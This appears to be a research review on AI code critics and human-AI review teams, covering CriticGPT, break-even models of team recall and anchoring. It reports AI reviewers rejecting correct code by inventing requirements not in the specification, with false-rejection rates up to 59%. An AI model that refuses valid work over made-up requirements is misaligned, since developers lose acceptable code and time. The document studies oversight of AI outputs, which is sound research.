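*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The study used 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and further checks. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, with tools for reading and running the code, and decided whether to accept it.

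| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, low effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 11% |

Here, extra effort mainly reduced missed bugs. False alarms were already rare, except for Haiku at medium effort, which rejected 20% of the correct changes. The sample favored hard bugs, because every wrong change had already passed a set of tests. It also left plenty of room for recall to improve.

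The size of this gain is uncertain. An AI model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request did not require the behavior that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the sample is too small to confirm that high effort helped any of the models.

Across all settings, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, their feedback described the defect that made the change wrong, so they had detected the problem but misjudged whether it justified rejection. Their instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A critic that has to give a verdict therefore needs two thresholds, one for mentioning a problem and another for rejecting the code because of it.

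### Models that reject correct code

Other 2026 studies found the reverse imbalance, where models caught nearly every bug but also rejected much of the correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The benchmark has 114 pairs of short modules (units of a hardware design). Each pair has a correct and a buggy version of the same design. A model sees the specification and one version, and decides without running the code whether that version is correct.

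Depending on the model, the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but 11 of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

| Model | Buggy modules missed | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
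| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The first three models look like points on a single curve, although they missed only four, one and zero buggy modules. The other models do not fit that curve. GPT-5.4 missed as many bugs as Claude Haiku 5.5 but rejected about 16 times as many correct modules, so a harsher critic can be worse without catching any more bugs.

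Mahmud found three common reasons why models rejected correct modules. The models misapplied Verilog's rules, for example on how many bits a value has. They invented requirements about timing or coding style that were not in the specification. They also objected to legal features of SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language.

Some of these errors came from the order in which the models wrote their answers. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Mahmud tested two changes on three of the models that had done poorly. Asking for the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but asking for step-by-step analysis after the verdict did not help. Combining the changes, so that the step-by-step analysis came before the verdict, raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points,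 mostly because the models rejected fewer correct modules.

Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help. In 93–94% of cases all five answers agreed, so a model that wrongly rejected a module usually did so every time.

Mahmud also used AI judges and some human review to check whether the models had rejected buggy modules for the right reasons. Overall, 94% of the rejections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the problem in only 41% of them.

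### Asking for explanations and fixes

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that a more demanding prompt can make a model judge code more harshly. Jin and Chen gave five models short Python programs and asked whether each program met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also told the model to explain any "no" and supply corrected code.

According to averages Farrag calculated from their results, the longer prompt raised the share of correct programs the models rejected from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered the share of buggy programs they accepted from 11.5% to 7.9%. Asking for a fix therefore made the models catch more bugs and raise more false alarms, although the request didn't tell them to be stricter.

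Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and added Java programs. The newer models rejected far fewer correct programs, but the longer prompt still raised the rate of wrongful rejections, from 10.6% with the short prompt to 16.0%. It could prevent almost no missed bugs, because the models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

Many of the apparent false alarms were correct. Jin and Chen's released code never ran the tests for one of their three benchmarks, and Farrag eventually found defects in 79 programs that had passed his initial audit. In one check of programs that at least one model had rejected, he confirmed 39 new defects, 29 of which a model had already identified. With corrected labels, wrongful rejections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag mostly looked for defects in programs that the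 models had rejected.

At the corrected rates, if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the models reject about 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs with either prompt. They also reject 3.3 correct programs with the short prompt and 5.3 with the longer one. The longer prompt produces two more false alarms, but it also gives the developer an explanation for each rejection and about nine fixes that pass the tests.

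Shen and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for rejecting correct changes. In 18 of 27 such rejections, the main complaint described a real defect that Django's official fix shared. Only one main complaint described a defect that does not occur. A person who checked only whether the complaints were true would have kept most of them. The person would also have needed to know what each change was supposed to do to see that these complaints were no reason to reject it.

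## What the CriticGPT experiment found when people worked with the critic

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who edited CriticGPT's output. CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model, so the results show what people added to a critic of that generation.

### The contractors' task

The contractors came from the same group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Nearly all the tasks came from ChatGPT's training data, and each consisted of a request and the code the model wrote in reply. The researchers used only answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and kept just the largest block of code from each.

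Contractors wrote a critique of this code. They could run the code, look things up in reference manuals or decline the task. They declined 4% of tasks, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken. The median critique took around fifty minutes.

For some tasks, contractors started with an empty response. For others, the researchers had already filled in the critic's comments, and the contractor could keep, reword or delete them and add new ones. This second arrangement is the human–critic team. Contractors had an advantage over CriticGPT, which could only read the request and the code, because they could also run the program and check how a library behaves.

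Other contractors then rated the critiques blind. They could refer to a description of the known bug and had to explain their ratings. More experienced contractors checked a random selection of this work, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

### How contractors edited the critic's comments

Contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them. They reworded comments less often and seldom added new ones, so they had few chances to raise recall.

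Another of CriticGPT's published critiques shows what useful editing might look like. Perry and colleagues had asked programmers for two Python functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT complained that one programmer's code does not handle text that cannot be encoded or a message that isn't a string, although the request had specified a string. It also complained that the decryption function returns raw bytes instead of text, so a user who encrypts `hello` and decrypts it gets back `b'hello'`.

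An editor could reasonably delete the first complaint as a nitpick and keep the second, which describes a real fault. The critique would then be shorter and more useful, but it would still miss any faults it had missed before.

Edit counts do not show how many deleted comments were false or how many added comments were right, and ratings of the finished critiques show only the net effect of the deletions and additions.

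### Comprehensiveness and false claims

Contractors working alone wrote the least comprehensive critiques, with the fewest nitpicks and false claims. When they started from CriticGPT's comments, their critiques were substantially more comprehensive, roughly matching CriticGPT's own. These critiques had more nitpicks and false claims than those the contractors wrote alone, but fewer than CriticGPT's. ChatGPT's critiques had the most nitpicks and false claims.

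Contractors working with the critic found more problems than contractors working alone, but were less accurate. Their reviews were more accurate than the critic's own output but no more complete. OpenAI's raters would otherwise have worked alone, so the main benefit for them was the increase in recall, which came from the critic.

McAleese and colleagues write that teams and critics "catch similar numbers of bugs". Their evidence is the comprehensiveness rating, not a count of bugs, and a contractor can find another bug without changing the rating. Suppose a program has three severe problems and the critic finds one. If the contractor adds a second, the critique still misses the third, so a rater could give both versions the same low score.

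A count of inserted bugs caught would have been more sensitive to such additions. The paper's main chart of inserted bugs caught covers contractors, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, but not the team.

### Passing the frontier without finding more

McAleese and colleagues also say that teams move beyond the "model-only frontier" by writing more comprehensive critiques. They found that teams do not increase comprehensiveness, but that finding is based on a different comparison.

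The frontier is CriticGPT's trade-off curve between comprehensiveness and spurious claims. A team passes it by making fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT does at the same level of comprehensiveness. The made-up figures below show how a team can do this without finding anything new.

| Reviewer | Critiques rated comprehensive | Critiques with a spurious claim |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, short critiques | 50% | 30% |
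| Critic, longer critiques | 60% | 45% |
| Contractor editing the longer critiques | 60% | 30% |

Adding a contractor did not make CriticGPT's longer critiques more comprehensive, but it brought spurious claims down to 30%. CriticGPT alone can reach that level only with its short critiques, which are 10 points less comprehensive than the ones it wrote with a contractor.

This result also suggests that contractors chose well when they deleted comments. Deleting at random would have removed comments about severe problems along with the false claims. CriticGPT's search does better than random deletion because it picks short critiques that the reward model scores highly, and the teams did even better. Contractors may still have deleted some true but less serious comments, since the comprehensiveness question covers only clear and severe problems.

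The frontier comparison used human-detected bugs, and it is hard to say whether this helped the team. People spot these bugs more easily than inserted ones, so contractors were more likely to notice any that the critic missed. But if the critic also caught them more easily, it left fewer for the contractors to add.

### Which critiques raters preferred

Raters also judged how good each critique was overall. Their instructions were to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues report three preference rates for human-detected bugs:

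| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error on either side of the estimate, so it is about half as wide as a 95% interval. At 95%, the ranges would be roughly 58–67% for CriticGPT against a contractor and 56–65% for the team. CriticGPT and the team therefore both beat unaided contractors by more than chance would explain.

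None of the three rates compares CriticGPT directly with the team, but the first two imply an answer. The following is a calculation from the published rates, not a result that McAleese and colleagues report. It uses the same assumption as their Elo scores, that a single score for each reviewer is enough to predict every match-up. The first step is to turn the two rates into odds:

CriticGPT against contractor: 0.628 / 0.372 = 1.688

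Team against contractor: 0.604 / 0.396 = 1.525

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of CriticGPT against the team, which convert back into a probability:

1.688 / 1.525 = 1.107

1.107 / (1 + 1.107) = 0.525

Raters would therefore prefer CriticGPT's critique to the team's about 52–53% of the time, a lead of about 18 Elo points. If the errors in the two published rates are independent, the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 46% to 59%, so the result is indistinguishable from a tie.

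A tie is a little surprising because the team's critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer false claims and nitpicks, so raters who followed their instructions should have preferred them. The team may have had a small advantage, since the interval extends to raters choosing its critiques 54% of the time. Raters may also have missed some of the false claims or responded to style, which McAleese and colleagues warn affects preference rates and can make models look better than they are.

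In its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI wrote that people with the critic's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the team's preference rate from the table, which measures how often another trainer preferred the assisted critique, not whether it found more bugs. The announcement omits the corresponding figure for CriticGPT alone, so a reader could easily assume that the team also did better than the critic.

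These rates depend heavily on the choice of bugs. On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time, compared with 62.8% on human-detected bugs. They also preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the contractors' on inserted bugs, but on human-detected bugs the two were almost exactly level, at 50.1% by the same calculation as above. The tie between CriticGPT and the team therefore may not hold for inserted bugs, where contractors were much weaker than the critic.

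### Would stronger reviewers have added more?

More skilled contractors might have found what CriticGPT missed, and McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely outperform the models of the time. But they say their contractors were a representative sample of the experienced people who did this work for ChatGPT and CriticGPT.

The experiment is a good test of whether critics would improve the ratings OpenAI was already collecting, but it does not show that people in general add no detections. Contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library. A specialist might have recognized a misused function that both the contractor and the critic overlooked.

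But McAleese and colleagues blamed the contractors' short reviews more than any lack of knowledge. If they are right, asking reviewers to keep searching after finding one or two faults might raise recall as much as hiring better programmers. The experiment did not test either change.

Some evidence also suggests that people overlook problems even in code they know well. Contractors inserted bugs into code, wrote their own "gold critiques" of it, and compared these with models' critiques. They occasionally judged a model's critique to be more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. Since they knew where the inserted bugs were, one likely explanation is that the model had found something else worth reporting.

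### Rechecking "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether CriticGPT could find errors in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless." CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer in a large subset of these, without the search procedure. Most of the answers were not code, so they differed from what CriticGPT had trained on.

When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. The test found hundreds of errors this way. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

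The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, whereas the 6% comes from rerating "flawless" answers without first selecting the ones with a critical critique. The figures therefore do not mean that the critic made people four times as likely to find an error. The table applies both rates to 1,000 "flawless" answers, with invented numbers for how many the critic flags.

| Method | Answers a person reviews | Answers downgraded |
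|---|---|---|
| Second review without a critic | 1,000 | 60 |
| Critic flags 100 answers | 100 | 24 |
| Critic flags 250 answers | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags 500 answers | 500 | 120 |

People find more errors in total with the critic only if it flags more than a quarter of the answers. If it flags exactly a quarter, they find the same number but do only a quarter of the reviews.

The critic could have helped both by choosing which answers people should look at again and by telling them what to look for. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed people to review the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The researchers also had no independent record of which answers were wrong, so if a contractor believed a false claim and marked down a good answer, that counted as an error found.

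In 76% of the flagged cases, the contractors did not report a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially, because they thought the complaint was either wrong or too minor. If OpenAI had automatically downgraded every flagged answer, about three in four of those downgrades would have gone against the contractors' judgment.

The result extends earlier evidence that critics help people review ordinary text. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, also reported that larger models were better at critiquing their own answers. Increasing model size improved the critiques more than the summaries. That was encouraging for using critics on more capable models, though the model in the 2022 work critiqued only summaries.

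### Choosing the correct program

For most of the study, McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more problems leads to better ratings. In one set of experiments they measured the ratings' accuracy directly, and the critics did not significantly improve it.

The experiment used problems similar to those in programming competitions, where a set of tests can determine whether a solution is correct. Each problem had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

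Contractors were slightly more accurate with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues report that the critics could not spot the bugs in the failing solutions.

The researchers suspect that the test gave the critic too little computation. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so they had to generate many solutions to each one to get a correct program, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. The result is therefore weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT and even weaker evidence about later critics.

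A critique can be less useful for choosing between answers than for listing faults. Suppose the critic correctly identifies a bug in the failing program but also reports a nonexistent one in the passing program. The contractor has to work out which complaint is true, and without being able to run the code, that may be no easier than judging the programs from scratch. If the critic misses the real bug, a contractor who rejects all its false claims is left with no help.

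### Short programs and an untested link to training

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether help from the critic leads to a better model. They would have had to train one model with ratings from contractors who had the critic's help and another with ratings from contractors who didn't, then compare the code the two models write, and they considered this too expensive.

They also say the result could be disappointing because a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce its own. If a hundred raters make unrelated mistakes, many will cancel out in training. But if they all work from the same critic's comments and accept the same mistaken complaint about, say, a safe way of opening files, the reward model will learn to penalize that safe method. Teams of a person and the critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone, but the ones that remain could be the hardest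 for people to recognize, which would make this problem worse.

The programs were also short. Answers averaged about 400 tokens in the part of the training data that has critiques by both models and people. The critic did not have to search through several files, and the study did not cover bugs whose cause is spread over many lines. In a large project, contractors might contribute more if they know how its parts fit together, or less if they can't read it all in the time available. OpenAI warned that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge extremely complex answers correctly.

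The researchers described the trained critic's rate of nitpicks and false claims as still "quite high", which left a lot for a person to delete. Editing would help less with a critic that rarely makes false claims. The later reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described can run the code to test some of its own complaints, which only the contractor could do in the CriticGPT experiment.

CriticGPT also gave its critique in a single step, so contractors could not ask it to defend a doubtful comment or explain how to reproduce a bug. McAleese and colleagues suggest that interactive methods might work better, such as debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

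OpenAI did not release the dataset because it came from the data used to train ChatGPT. So outside researchers can't use the contractors' edits to count how many true comments they deleted or how many real problems they added to the critiques.

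## When adding a person raises the number of bugs found

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how carefully a person has to delete a critic's claims, and how many missed bugs they have to add, for the team to find more bugs than the critic alone. The model is not a published result.

### A model of the editor

The model uses four numbers:

- r is the share of real bugs that the critic finds.
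- a is the probability that the person keeps a true claim.
- b is the probability that the person keeps a false claim.
- c is the probability that the person finds a bug the critic missed.

The team's recall is the share of bugs that the critic finds and the person keeps, plus the share that only the person finds:

team recall = ra + (1 − r)c.

Suppose 100 programs have one bug each. The critic catches 80 of the bugs and makes 60 false claims. The person keeps 95% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, and finds 20% of the bugs the critic missed (a = 0.95, b = 0.5, c = 0.2).

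| | Critic alone | Person's edits | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80 | 4 deleted, 4 added | 80 |
| False claims | 60 | 30 deleted | 30 |
| Precision | 57% | | 73% |
| Recall | 80% | | 80% |

Recall stays at 80%, although the person dropped four real bugs and found four others. An editor who deleted no true claims and added nothing would get the same recall. If a study reports only the total number of bugs found, readers can't tell whether an editor needs to delete more carefully, like the first, or search harder, like the second. The review can also get worse without any change in recall, for example if the four dropped bugs are security holes and the four new ones are rare crashes.

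The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues, who seldom added comments, were probably closer to the editor who changes little.

The formula for recall does not contain b, because deleting false claims affects only precision.

### The break-even point

The team finds more bugs than the critic if

ra + (1 − r)c > r,

which rearranges to

c > r(1 − a) / (1 − r).

The right-hand side is the break-even value of c. The table shows how this value, per 100 bugs, changes for a person who keeps 95% of true claims.

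| Critic's recall (r) | True claims the person deletes | Bugs the critic missed | Share of missed bugs the person must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 95% |

The more bugs the critic finds, the more true claims the person can delete by mistake, and the fewer missed bugs remain to offset those deletions. Once the critic's recall r exceeds 1/(2 − a), or about 95.2% here, adding the person would lower recall even if they found every bug the critic missed.

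Careful deletion therefore matters a great deal when the critic is strong. If the person keeps 99% of true claims instead of 95%, the break-even at r = 0.95 falls from 95% to 19%. A team could also let the person report additional bugs but not delete any claims. Recall could then never fall, but all the critic's false claims would stay.

Current critics fall in the middle of this range. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. Claude Opus 4.6 named the bug in its first five comments 47.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, released five months later, 71.9% of the time. For an editor with a = 0.95, that improvement raises the break-even from 4.6% to 12.8%.

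The reviewers did much worse on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. For a person who has that knowledge, the break-even is lower and c may be higher.

### Pooling two separate reviews

Instead of editing the critic's list, the person can review the code separately. The team then keeps every bug that either of them found. Let h be the person's own recall. If the two miss bugs independently, they both miss a given bug with probability (1 − r)(1 − h), so

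pooled recall = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − h).

If the critic finds 80% of bugs (r = 0.8) and the person alone finds 50% (h = 0.5), their pooled recall is 90%. Even a person who finds 20% of bugs alone would raise recall from the critic's 80% to 84%. This is the editing formula with a = 1, because nobody deletes anything, and c = h, because the person is as good at finding the bugs the critic missed as any others.

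Pooling also combines the false claims. If the person makes 10 false claims, the merged list has 90 true claims and 70 false ones, for a precision of 56%. Editing the merged list, with the same a and b as before, would give a recall of 85.5% and a precision of 71%. The team would find more bugs than in the editing example at almost the same precision, but it would need a full human review as well as the editing.

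### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption, because some bugs are hard for everyone. In the next example, half the bugs are easy for the critic (group 1) and half are hard for it (group 2). In every row, the critic's overall recall is 80% and the person's is 50%.

| Bugs the person finds hard | Critic misses (group 1, group 2) | Person misses (group 1, group 2) | Both miss | Pooled recall |
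|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 5%, 35% | 50%, 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Mostly group 2, like the critic | 5%, 35% | 20%, 80% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Mostly group 1, unlike the critic | 5%, 35% | 80%, 20% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

In the middle row, the person finds half of all bugs but only 27.5% of the ones the critic missed. A person's recall when working alone can therefore badly overstate what they would add to a critic's review.

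Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general rule:

share that both miss = (1 − r)(1 − h) + covariance.

The covariance measures whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. It is positive when they do and negative when each tends to catch the bugs the other misses.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the rule to two simulated railway-signalling programs, each seeded with eight faults. Some students read the code and others tested the programs. Readers missed one fault 15% of the time and testers missed it 94% of the time, while for another fault the rates were 81% and 28%. From these rates, the researchers calculated the share of faults that a reader and a tester would both miss. For one program it was 19.9%, close to the 19.4% expected if the two methods missed faults independently.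 For the other it was 17.9%, below the expected 21.7%, so the two methods complemented each other.

Using the same method twice finds fewer faults than two independent attempts would, unless every fault is equally hard to find. In the second program, two readers would both miss 25.3% of the faults, and two testers would both miss 32.9%. This is an argument for adding a person instead of running the same critic again, provided the person has different weaknesses.

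The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that people and AI reviewers miss some of the same bugs in real code. Their best AI reviewer missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change was merged, but 35.8% of the bugs that people found only after the merge. If people and the AI missed bugs independently, these rates should be about equal, though the two groups of bugs came from different records and may differ in other ways. The overlap is only partial, since the AI reviewer caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had escaped human review, and people had caught some that it missed.

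### What experiments on human–AI teams found

The editing formula also applies when an AI proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. In that case, r is the AI's accuracy, a is the chance that the person keeps a right answer, and c is the chance that the person corrects a wrong one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two tasks from one study that had the same design and an equally accurate AI:

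| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, for a net loss of four correct answers per 100. With the birds, people and the AI together got 17 more answers right per 100 than the AI alone. The AI alone got 27 per 100 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

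The same pattern appeared in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that covered 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, teams did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

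This fits the break-even formula, since a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct and more right answers that the person could wrongly change. But the evidence for code review is indirect. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and many experiments reported only overall accuracy, which would not clearly show the effect of an editor who removes false claims without changing recall. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, teams of people and AI did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could be due to chance. Editing a critique involves both kinds of work, because the person judges existing claims and writes new ones.

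The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up covering 420 papers on generative AI. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers.

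Teams did better in the follow-up when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In code review, the person might check how a change affects the rest of the project while the critic looks for local faults. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so this result does not show that the division caused the improvement.

### When the two parties' errors differ

People can correct an AI only where they are right and it is wrong. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated that a person's judgments in image classification had a correlation of about 0.4 with a neural network's and about 0.7 with another person's. Combining a person with a network could therefore beat combining two people or two networks, even when one partner was somewhat less accurate. But the two had to be fairly close in accuracy, and a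 large gap would have ruled out an advantage even if their judgments had been uncorrelated. A statistical model combined the answers, so the result does not depend on a person knowing when to trust the AI.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported a similar pattern when people made the final decision. AI help produced smaller gains on Amazon book reviews, where the AI's errors correlated much more strongly with people's errors than in the study's other tasks.

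People and AI can raise very different points when they review the same code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review code on which people had made 447 useful comments. The model raised only 10% of the points those people had made. It also made 1,189 comments that matched none of theirs, and the researchers judged about 40% of a sample of these meaningful. If the sample is representative, the model added roughly 475 meaningful comments, about as many as the useful ones people had made. GPT-4 Turbo is an older model, so newer ones may perform differently. Many of the comments also concerned code quality rather than bugs, so some of the difference may reflect taste.

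Even when the AI has something to add, people may not know when to rely on it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who knows that an AI's forecasts are informative but not exactly how accurate they are. The person can always find a way to benefit if the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from their own. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. In tests with GPT-5 models, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for forecasts of events and 0.22 for forecasts of social science experiments. Prompts meant to make the AI think differently produced a negative correlation in only one of 12 cases.

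People may also treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it comes from knowledge they already share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that, because of this mistake, a person and an AI working together can outperform each working alone only if their knowledge does not overlap too much. For example, if a programmer and an AI critic both learned the same outdated rule about a library, each could make the other's false claim look more credible.

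When people and AI make different errors, one way to combine them is to send people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences that needed fact-checking. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's answers for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the gain, but a range of other cutoffs also raised accuracy.

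This approach only partly works for a critic's list. A critic can assign low confidence to a claim it makes, but when it misses a bug, there is no claim to score.

### What the model leaves out

The formula for team recall holds for any team if a and c are averages measured from its work. Using it to predict recall with a different critic, a longer list or a more tired reviewer requires assuming that a and c will stay the same.

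Fatigue could lower both. If checking 60 false claims leaves the person less time to search and c falls from 0.2 to 0.1, recall in the original example drops from 80% to 78%. Practice may also change how people use AI help. Jain and colleagues found that some forms of assistance stopped helping, or became harmful, as raters gained experience.

A critic's claim can also lead the person to a different bug. Someone who checks a false complaint about a loop may notice a real error two lines below it. If this happened with three of the missed bugs in the example, recall would rise to 83%. Deleting false claims before the person sees them would then remove some that lead to real bugs.

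However, Crupi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, and those who started from an AI's review focused on the places the AI had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. An editor may therefore find fewer of the bugs the critic missed than the same person would in a separate review.

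## How the timing and form of AI help change what reviewers find

Contractors in the CriticGPT experiment started from a critique the AI had already written. They could instead have searched the code before reading the AI's comments, or seen only the evidence behind each comment. Experiments on code review, interface design, court filings and fact-checking suggest that these choices affect how often people catch what the AI missed.

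### Starting from ChatGPT's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the 29-developer experiment that Crupi and colleagues describe. The researchers injected 48 issues into six small programs, including a stopwatch and a to-do list, each in Java and Python versions. They classified about 70% of the issues as maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, and the rest as functional defects, such as wrong logic. They avoided obvious faults, such as bugs that crash the program.

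Developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition they had no help. In another they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. In the "complete review" condition, they started from a list of every injected issue. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers it came from an automatic tool.

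| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

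ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the injected issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews covered a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help.

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews, so deleting good comments does not explain this. (The means in the table give 81%, probably because developers deleted a larger share of the longer lists.) When they started from the complete review, they usually kept everything. But they rarely found injected issues that were not already on ChatGPT's list.

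Developers who started with ChatGPT's list of issues added about 4.7 of their own per review (the total minus the ChatGPT issues they kept), compared with 7.7 for developers who started without one. Some drop was inevitable, because ChatGPT had already listed issues that the first group would otherwise have reported.

Developers in everyday work seem less willing to accept an AI's suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. But adopting a suggestion means changing the code, while Tufano's participants only had to leave a comment in place.

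### How much did the list narrow the search?

If a developer and ChatGPT had reviewed the code separately and merged their lists, the pooling formula would predict that together they find

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%

of the injected issues. This is a rough calculation, since it mixes a mean with a median and assumes that the two miss issues independently.

The formula for an editor gives a similar picture. If developers kept every true comment, their recall of 50% implies that they found a share c of the issues ChatGPT missed, where

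0.42 + 0.58c = 0.50, so c ≈ 0.14.

They therefore found about one in seven of the issues missing from ChatGPT's list, while developers with no help found about half of all the issues.

One explanation is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a starting point. Another is that ChatGPT mostly found issues that developers would have found anyway. In the extreme case, if developers working alone found everything ChatGPT finds, merging separate reviews would also give 50%, so starting from the list would not have lowered the figure. Tufano and colleagues released the reviews, so other researchers could test this by merging each unaided review with ChatGPT's review of the same program.

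The lines that developers commented on are better evidence of anchoring. A typical review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the same lines as one another. On a program that converts numbers, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three developers who had ChatGPT's review.

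This overlap matters most when several people review the same change, because a second reviewer is useful for catching what the first one missed. If both start from the same AI review and look in the same places, they are more likely to miss the same bugs.

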